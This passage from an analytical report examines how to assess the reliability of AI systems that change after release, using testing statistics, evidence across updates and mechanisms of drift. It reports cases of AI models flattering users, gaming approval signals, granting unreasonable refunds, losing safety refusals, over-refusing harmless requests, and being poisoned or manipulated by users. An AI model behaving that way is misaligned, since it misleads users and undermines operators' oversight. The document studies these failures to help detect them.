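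"95 per cent confidence" describes how often a bad system would pass the test, not the probability that this system is good enough. If nearly every system from a supplier is bad, most of those that pass will be bad ones that passed by chance. To say how probable it is that this system is good, the tester also needs an estimate of how likely it was to be good before the test.

*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* names two of the assumptions the calculation depends on. The tester must recognise every failure and report no false ones, and each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real use. For the returns assistant, somebody must know the right label for each message, and the test must include rambling and misspelt messages.

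The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 messages come from 300 customers who each wrote ten times about a broken kettle, the test may provide little more evidence than 300 independent cases would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can avoid assuming independence by including doubts about it in the calculation.

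Finally, *p* must be the same from the first case to the last. A frozen model meets this requirement if its conditions of use do not change, but an adaptive system may not.

### The 1993 results on very high reliability

Aviation faces the problem in the last row of the table, because regulators want a catastrophic failure to be no more likely than one in a billion per hour of flight. To exclude a higher rate at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3 × 10^9 hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, which would take a single aircraft more than 340,000 years.

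In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for a way round this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the testers would still wait an average of 114 years for a failure.

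One of two possible shortcuts is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but the testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last of those faults to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of them will hardly ever fail on the same input. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, versions failed together far more often than they would have if failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test as much as they would for a single program. Butler and Finelli concluded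 that people must either accept lower reliability requirements or stop trying to demonstrate such reliability by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a different argument. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. On their model, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another 1,000 without one is one half.

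A strong prior belief in the program would help, but it would need evidence of its own. An assessor who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed it at the start. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence to support such a belief in proofs, good development methods and experience with similar products. Each helped, but even together they were not enough. They advised designing systems so that no program has to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance, which never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

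The same arithmetic applies to cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. Computing power has grown enormously since 1993, but using it to simulate driving helps only if the simulated miles represent real ones.

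Most products need far less than this. The returns assistant might be acceptable if it mislabels fewer than one message in 1,000, and the operator could confirm that with a week of results from a fixed version. But if the assistant changes during that week, the operator may have too little evidence even for this modest requirement. Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that testers need more cases when the failure rate varies over time, because they must estimate the rate at each moment.

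### When the version changes every 500 conversations

Suppose that the assistant updates itself after every 500 conversations and that all 500 with one version go well. Solving (1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05 gives a failure rate *p* of about 0.6 per cent, so the operator can exclude only rates above that for this version, at 95 per cent confidence. The next version starts with no record, so no version will have a record longer than 500 conversations, however many years the assistant runs.

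Adding together the records of several versions limits only their average failure rate, and the rate of the version in use may be higher. Six versions with 500 failure-free conversations each make 3,000, which is enough to exclude an average failure rate of 0.1 per cent. But suppose that the first five versions never fail and the sixth fails 0.6 per cent of the time. The average is then exactly 0.1 per cent, and the sixth version would still get through its 500 conversations without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.994^500 is about 0.05. The operator would then see 3,000 conversations without a failure, although the version in use had a failure rate six times the 0.1 per cent that the combined record seemed to exclude.

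This is the worst case, and six successive versions of a product usually have a lot in common. But the operator cannot tell how much from the conversations and would have to learn it from something else, such as what the update changed.

If the assistant learns after every conversation, each version has a record of only one conversation. One conversation without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

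One response is to run a stored set of 2,995 test messages on every new version before release. This works well if the developers leave enough time for it, the new version has not learned from the messages, and the messages resemble what customers write now. If developers keep adjusting an update until it passes, the set gradually becomes part of the training material, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

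### A year of weekly updates

Small risks also accumulate over repeated updates. Suppose that the assistant's provider releases an update every week and that 2 per cent of updates introduce a serious defect. The chance of at least one such defect in a year is 1 − 0.98^52, or about 65 per cent. If a check before release catches nine out of ten of these defects, 0.2 per cent of updates reach users with one, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.998^52, or about 10 per cent. With the same check and daily updates, it would be about 52 per cent.

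These figures assume that every update carries the same risk, that one bad update doesn't change the chance of another, and that the check is equally good every week. Real updates can break all three assumptions. If defects cluster, perhaps because one rushed month produces most of them, there will be more clean years and some very bad ones. The check may also get worse without anyone noticing, because one built around last year's defects could catch nine in ten of those but far fewer of a new kind.

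A fixed system takes the 2 per cent risk only once, but it also keeps the defects it was released with. Updates remove defects as well as adding them, and they can adapt a system to changes in its surroundings. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a failed repair can do unlimited harm, and they cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

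A few bad versions can also account for nearly all the risk. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, while the other 10 per cent have a one-in-a-hundred chance. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. Making the good models safer would hardly change that figure. Likewise, an operator may gain more from catching a rare disastrous update than from improving the ordinary ones.

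### Carrying old evidence forward

Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would also be a mistake, because fifty good updates in a row are evidence about how a supplier works. Under a formula given by Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts should give the next attempt a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the fifty-first update that is 51/52, or about 98 per cent. So nearly a year of good weekly updates, with no other evidence, justifies roughly the 2 per cent risk used above. Littlewood and Strigini think even this may be too optimistic, since a new product often differs from earlier ones in ways that matter.

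Bishop and colleagues offer a more hopeful calculation. They estimate how likely a vehicle is to avoid accidents over its next stretch of operation, which might be a few times as long as its record so far, rather than trying to show that its accident rate is very low over its whole life. If that stretch also goes well, the longer record supports a prediction about a longer stretch.

Their simplest version starts with a prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have a fault, call the chance of an accident on each trip *q*. After *T* trips without an accident, the probability that the next *kT* trips are also free of accidents is

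[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^((*k*+1)*T*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*T*].

Nobody knows *q*, so the assessor uses whichever value gives the worst answer. That value is intermediate, because a large *q* would probably have caused an accident already, and a tiny one would probably leave the next stretch safe. With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, a fault with the worst value of *q* had about a 69 per cent chance of causing no accident so far, and the formula gives 0.94. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure at the start can therefore be about 94 per cent sure of avoiding accidents for five times as long as the system has already run.

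Claims about shorter periods need less prior belief. The assessor needs a prior of 0.82 to be 95 per cent sure about a further period as long as the record. A prior of 0.07 is enough for a period 4 per cent as long as the record. For a period a hundred times as long, the prior must already be 0.95, so the record adds almost nothing.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a somewhat similar approach in civil aviation. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million. The tests cannot support a claim about all those flights, but they may support one about the first six months with a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet.

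In this model, one accident destroys all the confidence gained so far. The method also assumes that the chance of an accident stays the same, which Bishop and colleagues say is certain only if neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes. A self-driving crane in a factory might meet this condition, but a car sold to the public would meet it only for the short periods between upgrades.

They say that if the manufacturer can show convincingly that an upgrade does not make the car less safe, it can still count the earlier versions' clean miles as if the latest version had driven them. Any error would then be on the cautious side. They add that with machine learning, nobody can assume that an attempted repair lowers the accident rate, which might just go up and down.

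### What must be believed about the change

For an old record to count in full, someone must have good reason to believe four things:

1. The intended behaviour is the same, so an answer that was right last year is still right.
2. The cases are of the same kind as before, or easier.
3. The new version fails no more often on those cases than the old one did.
4. All this will also be true of any further changes during the period that the claim covers.

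The reason cannot be the clean record itself, since that belongs to the old version.

Usually nobody can be certain of these things, so the old record counts in part. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much it counts for a self-driving car that has driven through the winter and now faces the summer. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer conditions are no more dangerous than winter ones. The claim is that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving situations. It has handled 200 summer situations without a failure. With no winter record, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this minimum to 89.9 per cent. Another 120 failure-free summer situations would add about as much, and further winter driving adds less and less.

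The old evidence therefore counted for roughly an eighth of its size. This figure depends on the assessor's starting beliefs and applies to the same car in a different season. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues study a case closer to a software update, using an older system's failure history to help assess its replacement.

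Old evidence loses value over successive updates at a rate that depends on how well the operator understands each change. Suppose the operator is 95 per cent sure that the current assistant is good enough, and 98 per cent sure that each update makes it no worse. In the worst case, each update lowers the first figure by 2 percentage points. The operator can still be at least 75 per cent sure after ten updates, but after 48 the guaranteed minimum is zero. If a check reduces the doubt about each update to 0.2 per cent, the operator can still be about 85 per cent sure after a year of weekly updates. New clean conversations would add to this confidence.

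Some changes are easy to understand. If the shop extends the period for faulty goods from 365 days to 730, a programmer can run the old and new refund programs on all 2,000 inputs. Exactly 365 answers should differ, and all the evidence about the others still applies. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar practice in engineering, where designers improve one part at a time and leave the rest alone. This works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Retraining a neural network can alter every weight at once, so engineers cannot isolate an unchanged part in the same way.

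Operators can still compare the old and new versions on a sample. Suppose both versions of the language model give the same label to each of 2,995 recent messages. By the earlier formula, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the versions disagree on at most 0.1 per cent of such messages, and therefore that the new version's failure rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. If the operator had already shown that the old version fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, the limit for the new version is 0.2 per cent. Confidence in that limit is 90 per cent, because either test could have given a misleading result. The operator does not have to judge whether the labels are right as long as the two versions agree.

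An update meant to improve the labels will disagree with the old version on some messages, and people then have to examine those messages to decide which version was right. A higher average score does not by itself show that the new version is better. *SGM* (2025), a paper on systems that modify themselves, reports a change to an image classifier that raised accuracy by an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs. One statistical lower bound on the true effect was a loss of 79.66 points, so the test did not certify the change as an improvement. The bound makes few assumptions about how results vary, so it is very pessimistic with so few runs, and the change may well have been a good one.

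All these comparisons require a version that does not change during testing, so the designers of an assistant that learns from every conversation would have to design it to pause learning for the tests.

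## Finding how adaptation can lead away from the intended behaviour

If the operator of the returns assistant pauses its learning, runs the tests and finds new errors, the right fix depends on what caused them. More training on customer feedback might fix one kind of error and make another worse. The six mechanisms below account for most of the known cases. They often occur together but leave different traces.

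### Learning a proxy for the goal

A learning system needs a signal that separates better behaviour from worse, and the signal is rarely the goal itself. For example, an operator may want customers to get correct answers but be able to record only whether they pressed a thumbs-up button. Researchers call such a substitute a proxy. Suppose some customers wrongly believe they have a year to return an unwanted kettle. If 60% of them approve of a polite correction and 80% approve of an answer that agrees with them, a system that learns from approval will learn to agree.

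In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

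OpenAI's stored evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

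When a system learns a proxy, the measure it learns from keeps improving while an independent measure of the goal stays level or falls. OpenAI had no independent measure of sycophancy except its testers' impressions. The trial users' approval was not independent, because the training had rewarded much the same thing.

A customer's thanks can be a misleading training signal. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models serve 30 simulated airline and shop customers a day. Each night, each model trained on the conversations that a separate program judged successful, based on the customer's last words. The customers could not see the company's database, so they often gave sincere thanks for a cancellation or an exchange that had not gone through. About 80 per cent of the conversations the models learned from were failures. After 30 days, the larger model completed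 4 per cent of the test tasks, down from 23 per cent.

A system can also pick up a proxy from its memory, without any training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, the models repeated what had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical assistant reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. No model behaved this way without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

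### Forgetting earlier skills

Retraining a neural network on a new task can change all of its weights at once, including those that an old task depends on. This can severely damage earlier skills, a problem that researchers have known about since the late 1980s and call catastrophic forgetting.

Adaptation can lead a system away from its intended behaviour even when every lesson is correct. In one version of Kongsilp's experiment, the model learned only from successes confirmed by the benchmark's database check. About three quarters of these came from airline customers, whom the small models served more successfully. The larger model's score rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks but fell from 11 to 6 per cent on shop tasks. It also fell from 32 to 10 per cent on telephone problems, which the model never practised.

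Safety behaviour can fade in the same way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two language models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, and both models complied with more harmful requests after the training than before. A standard remedy is to mix examples of the behaviour the model should keep into the training data. On one model, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to an average of 51 percentage points below its original level, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous to 53 points above their original level.

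Everyday use may not reveal forgetting, because forgetting affects skills that recent data do not involve. If nobody has returned a faulty lawnmower since October, nobody will notice in February that the assistant can no longer handle such a return. The operator has to keep tests for old skills and run them even after unrelated updates.

A model that scores low on a skill may still have the underlying knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored a lost ability. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on sequences from a version with some rules removed. The models soon stopped following the removed rules, but their internal representation of those rules deteriorated only after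 much longer training. An operator may therefore be able to repair a lost skill with little effort, but unwanted behaviour that was trained out of a model may also only be hidden.

### Dependence on the order of data

The order of doctors' responses can change how the adaptive medication alert behaves. Suppose the software keeps a dismissal score for each alert, starting at 0.5. The score moves halfway towards 1 when a doctor dismisses the alert and halfway towards 0 when a doctor heeds it. Two dismissals followed by two heeded alerts take the score from 0.5 to 0.75, 0.875, 0.44 and 0.22. Two heeded alerts followed by two dismissals take it to 0.25, 0.125, 0.56 and 0.78. If the software then stops interrupting for scores above 0.6, the same four responses in a different order leave the alert on in one hospital and off in another. Smaller steps would reduce the difference, and a plain average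 of the four responses would remove it.

Neural networks usually learn in steps, so the latest data can have a disproportionate effect. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) trained a language model on two blocks of examples, one of definitions and one of critiques of research methods, in both orders. The model scored 9.6 percentage points higher on questions that need several steps of reasoning when the definitions came last.

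Before the experiment, Siboni and Rostami wrote down a rule for predicting such effects, which was that the type of example that helps more should come last. The rule held for one of five pairs of example types, the opposite happened for another, and the results for the other three were unclear. They were much better at predicting which mixtures of examples would help, with less than half the error of a forecast that ignored the mixture.

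The order of training can also leave a difference that tests of the current version may not reveal. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of one partly trained model different final portions of text and then the same instruction training. The copies scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The researchers then gave every copy the same further update, meant to make answers more helpful. The refusal rate fell by 32 points in a copy whose last text was ordinary web pages, and by 24 points in one whose last text discussed dangerous requests.

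When two copies of a model were trained on both web text and safety text, the copy trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals. The effect almost disappeared in a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so it may be small in commercial models. Still, it suggests that two versions with equal scores may respond differently to the next update. The direct way to detect dependence on order is to train several copies on the same data in different orders and measure how far they differ.

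### Outputs that shape later inputs

A system that learns in use often learns from data that its own actions helped to produce. Suppose a shop's home page shows each visitor one of two equally good kettles, and every visitor buys the kettle she sees. The page shows each kettle with a probability equal to its share of past sales, a process mathematicians call Pólya's urn. Each kettle has sold once. After 98 more sales, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that one kettle has at least 90 of the 100 sales. The shop's manager would see a clear favourite, although visitors have no preference. The manager could detect this feedback loop by showing a few visitors either kettle with equal probability. Those visitors would buy the two kettles about equally often.

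The medication alert also has a loop of this kind, because fewer doctors notice an alert once the software has moved it to the margin. If the software counts an unnoticed alert as a dismissed one, it will classify the alert as useless.

Kongsilp studied a small model that made purchases in an online shop over a simulated year. The model judged its own attempts with the help of the shopper's comments, and each night it trained on those it judged successful. Its average score on separate test purchases rose to 52 out of 100 around the sixth day, was back at its starting level of 15 by the fourteenth, and was 5 at the end of the year. A copy that trained only on real successes reached 64 and stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Nightly training was therefore sustainable here, but training on attempts the model wrongly judged successful made the next day's attempts worse.

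A few bad lessons could sharply lower a model's score. In another experiment, a separate program judged the attempts from the shopper's reaction. Two of five copies scored 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three fell to 3 or below after the first night, because each had learned from one to three failures for which the shopper had politely thanked it. Most of what these models learned was to complete a purchase, and the collapsed ones had mostly stopped buying. All five models were very small by current standards, so larger models may well be more robust.

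An agent with a memory can create a feedback loop without changing its parameters. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that such an agent has no clear boundary between training and evaluation, so it may write an error into its memory and build on it. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. When the same researchers studied models that trained on coding problems they had generated themselves, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Regular tests would probably give some warning of a gradual decline, but little or none of a sudden one.

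Agents can also become less safe by remembering harmless, successful work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect notes from ordinary tasks and then gave them harmful requests. All seven became less safe. An agent using GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of one set of harmful requests before it had any notes and 51 per cent afterwards. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38 per cent, so the increase came from the content of the notes, which described how to get things done but rarely when to stop.

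*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as personal assistants, comparing agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. One of the self-changing agents wrote itself a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. The self-changing agents completed 47 per cent of the final tasks, against 36 per cent for the others, but they behaved unsafely in 44 per cent of them, while the others never behaved unsafely.

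That contrast overstates how much safer the unchanging agents are, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the unchanging agents would handle safely and the self-changing agents would not. Over all the tasks tried during the search, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 32 per cent for the self-changing agents and 24 per cent for the unchanging ones. This difference of 8 percentage points is a better guide, though it also comes from a search for failures.

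### Manipulation and poisoned data

If a system learns from its users, some of them may try to teach it the wrong things. The classic case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft meant it to get better at conversation by talking to people. Users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days later, the company wrote that it had stress-tested Tay under many conditions, but that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack.

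Some of the worst messages from Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from a "repeat after me" function, which a fixed program could also have had. It is unclear how much of the rest came from learning. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) treats the case as a warning. Microsoft could solve the problem by switching Tay off, but a self-learning machine that acts in the physical world could do more lasting harm before anyone stopped it.

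Attackers can also poison the data a system learns from, so that it behaves normally until a certain word or situation appears. Filtering out most of the poison may not be enough. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that, in small models, adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect. Agents that collect tools from the internet have a similar weakness. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Of six models, the one that refused most often did so only 7 per cent of the time, although an explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69 per cent.

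The sources of the feedback an assistant learns from often reveal a sudden attack, for example if twenty new accounts supplied most of the week's feedback on one product. Slow manipulation is harder to detect. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any step. Attackers can cause such drift, but so can a biased environment. If the assistant's refund approval rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, comparing it with the previous day's version will not reveal the change, but after 100 days the rate will be 10 percentage points higher than the original version's. The operator therefore needs to keep the approved version and compare later versions with it.

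### Regressions behind a better average

An update can improve a system overall and still make it worse for people who know it well. Suppose that accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent. In 100 typical cases, the change might look like this:

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the update | 86 | 4 |
| Wrong before the update | 6 | 4 |

The update corrected six cases in every 100 and broke four others, raising the system's accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. An experienced user might have learned which ten cases the old version got wrong, checked those herself and accepted the other 90, so that her finished work had no errors. If she kept working this way after the update, she would accept four wrong answers in every 100, and the accuracy of her finished work would fall from 100 to 96 per cent. She would also waste time checking six cases that the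 system now gets right. A colleague who accepted every answer without checking would benefit from the update, because his errors would fall from ten to eight.

Real updates show the same pattern. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, then tested it on subjects that the update was not supposed to affect. Accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong, which implies that about 4.4 per cent became right and 3.3 per cent became wrong. Another 2.2 per cent changed from one wrong answer to another. Across the updates of this type that they tried, which taught either a subject or a new policy, only 7 to 36 per cent of the changed answers were within the intended area.

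In the best-known study of changes in a commercial model, published in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under the same name. They first asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 98 per cent in March to 2 per cent in June. Critics pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score near zero by switching its usual answer from "yes" to "no". When the researchers added 500 numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, improved on the same questions over the same months.

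They also gave 50 programming problems to GPT-4. In March, 52 per cent of its answers ran and passed the tests as submitted. In June only 10 per cent did, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70 per cent of the June answers passed. The model had become better at programming, but a company whose software ran the answers directly would have seen most of them fail.

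Testers who compare two versions on the same cases should count the changes in each direction. They also need to compare the old version with itself, because answers can change without an update. Usama and Qadir found that processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of a model's answers in open-ended conversation, because of tiny rounding differences in the calculations. For multiple-choice answers, this variation was small enough for the effect of an update to stand out.

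### What is impossible to predict, and what is only expensive

Calling an adaptive system unpredictable can mean either that its behaviour after a change is expensive to find out or that it cannot yet be known. That behaviour depends on the system's present version, the way it learns and the data it learns from. If all three exist, someone can make the change on a copy and test the result, though this may be very expensive. If the data will come from next month's customers, nobody can know the result today.

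Checking the planned updates in this section is expensive because it requires training the new version and then testing it. A test for sycophancy would probably have exposed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release. The right tests on a trained version can also reveal forgetting, dependence on order and hidden regressions. Siboni and Rostami's rule for order mostly failed to predict results, but they could still measure the effect of each order afterwards.

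Learning in use is different, especially with feedback loops or attackers. In the kettle example, the shop could know every detail of the program and still say only that each split is equally likely. Even a range of probabilities for what attackers will do is doubtful, because they can find out what the defenders expect and do something else.

Nobody knows which inputs either kind of system will receive, but testers can find out in advance how a fixed system would respond to each one. The response of a system that learns in use also depends on everything that came before. With ten kinds of message, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 conversations. A well-known theorem in computing theory rules out any general method for deciding what an arbitrary program will do, but it covers hand-written programs as much as learning ones, so it cannot explain why the learning ones are harder to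 rely on.

Some limits on an adaptive system's behaviour can be known even when the behaviour itself is unpredictable. No sequence of conversations can make the returns assistant pay a refund after 400 days, because learning cannot alter the refund program. Usama and Qadir also show that testers can establish an upper limit on the unintended changes from a planned update. With a suitable training method, a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled cases were enough to show that at most 5 per cent of multiple-choice answers outside the update's intended area had changed.

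Some of the same problems reach fixed systems when their surroundings change:

| Mechanism | Can anyone know the result in advance? | Does it affect a fixed system? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a proxy | For a planned update, yes, if a test measures the goal separately | Yes. A frozen model keeps any proxy from its training, and the proxy may stop matching the goal |
| Forgetting | For a planned update, yes, by testing old skills again | No, though its knowledge can become outdated |
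| Order of data | For a planned update, yes, by training and testing | Not after release |
| Feedback loop | In use, often only the range of possible results | Yes, if its outputs change what people do, but its own responses stay the same |
| Manipulation | In use, only limits that the attacker cannot alter | Yes. Attackers can look for inputs that it handles badly |
| Hidden regression | For a planned update, yes, by comparing case by case | Yes, if a new law or policy makes some of its right answers wrong |

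A fixed system can be manipulated. Someone who discovers that the phrase "stopped working overnight" always produces the label "faulty" can use it until the operator notices, and can tell others. But using the phrase does not change how the system treats anyone else. If the assistant learns from its conversations, a hundred people using the phrase dishonestly may also change the label it gives an honest customer.

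## Deciding how much change to allow after release

If the returns assistant never learns from its conversations, dishonest customers cannot change how it treats honest ones. But it also cannot learn that this year's kettles switch themselves off when they run dry, which puzzled customers keep reporting as a fault. Its operator has to weigh these risks against each other, as does a regulator that approves aircraft or medical devices. There are four main choices:

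1. Freeze the system and keep using the version that passed the tests.
2. Retrain it from time to time and assess each new version before release.
3. Approve a class of changes in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass.
4. Let the system learn in use and assure the learning process.

### The best case for each choice

Freezing a system after release keeps the evidence about it valid for longest. Every case without a failure adds to the record of the same version, users learn where it tends to fail, and investigators can rerun the exact software involved in an accident. Freezing suits tasks that hardly change. Runways will probably look much the same in ten years, so a network that detects them has little to gain from new training and could get worse.

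Assessing each new version suits a system whose surroundings change over months, such as a bank's fraud detector. The version under test does not change during the test, someone decides whether to release it, and the bank can go back to last month's version if the new one performs badly. But each assessment takes time and money. If a regulator needs a year to review an update, people keep using the older version for that year, even if the new one is better.

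Advance approval reduces that delay. The developer and the regulator agree once on which changes are allowed and how to test them, and the developer can then make several updates without asking again. They set the tests and the pass mark before anyone has seen a result, so nobody can pick a test because a new version happens to do well on it.

Learning in use makes the most sense when the right response differs from one user to the next, or changes faster than developers could release new versions. Spammers can reword their messages within hours, and a person who finds a real message in the spam folder can move it back. The powered mobility device for a child with disabilities is a harder case, because a mistake could cause an injury. A designer could let the device learn how much to help while a fixed program limits its speed.

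One product can combine several choices. The hospital's medication alert might keep its warfarin rule frozen, receive a reviewed model update twice a year, and learn during use only how to order minor warnings.

### What freezing costs

A static model can become less accurate as conditions change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that adaptation can compensate for changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement that gradually reduce a static model's accuracy. The speed and form of this decline vary a good deal.

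In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predicted which patients would develop sudden kidney damage during their stay. They then applied the unchanged models to the next nine years of admissions. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they overestimated the risk itself. The overestimate grew over the years in the models based on regression, a traditional statistical method, but stayed small in a neural network and another machine-learning model.

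Errors in predicted risk matter when doctors act on the predictions. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10 per cent risk, about ten should develop the condition. If only six do, a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 8 per cent is treating people whose true risk is 6 per cent. The hospital could correct much of this by rescaling the model's output, but someone would have to test that change too.

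A system's surroundings can also change suddenly. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues reported on a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. As COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals in 2020, the model's daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the number of inpatients fell by 35 per cent. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The researchers did not measure how many alerts were wrong, and some of the extra ones were probably right, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But the nurses responding to the alerts had less time for each. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

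### How often to replace a model

Waiting too long lets errors build up, but each update can introduce new ones. A simple calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose that a frozen model's error rate rises by *d* percentage points a month, and that retraining brings it back to its starting level. If the operator retrains every *n* months, the average extra error is *dn*/2 points. Suppose also that each update has a 2 per cent chance of a defect that adds 40 points to the error rate for a quarter of a month, until the operator withdraws it. The expected cost of an update, *c*, is then 0.02 × 40 × 0.25 = 0.2 points of error for one month, or *c*/*n* when spread over the *n* months between updates. The total, *dn*/2 + *c*/*n*, is lowest when

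*n* = √(2*c*/*d*).

If the error rate rises by 0.2 points a month, the best interval between updates is about six weeks. If it rises a tenth as fast, the best interval is about four and a half months. A check that catches nine out of ten defects reduces *c* to 0.02, which shortens the best interval at the faster rate to about two weeks. Better testing therefore makes each update safer and justifies updating more often.

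The calculation leaves out the cost of testing. It also gives a few disastrous days the same weight as many slightly worse months, which may be reasonable when the harm is misfiled messages but not when it is deaths. Aviation regulators are therefore much more cautious than they would be if they followed the formula.

### Aviation: new versions, but no learning in flight

The FAA's 2024 roadmap lets a designer record data while a system is in service, train a new version on that data and deploy it. But each new version must go through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often a designer can release one. The agency wants methods that match the assurance effort to the size of the revision, so that a small update needs less work than a new product.

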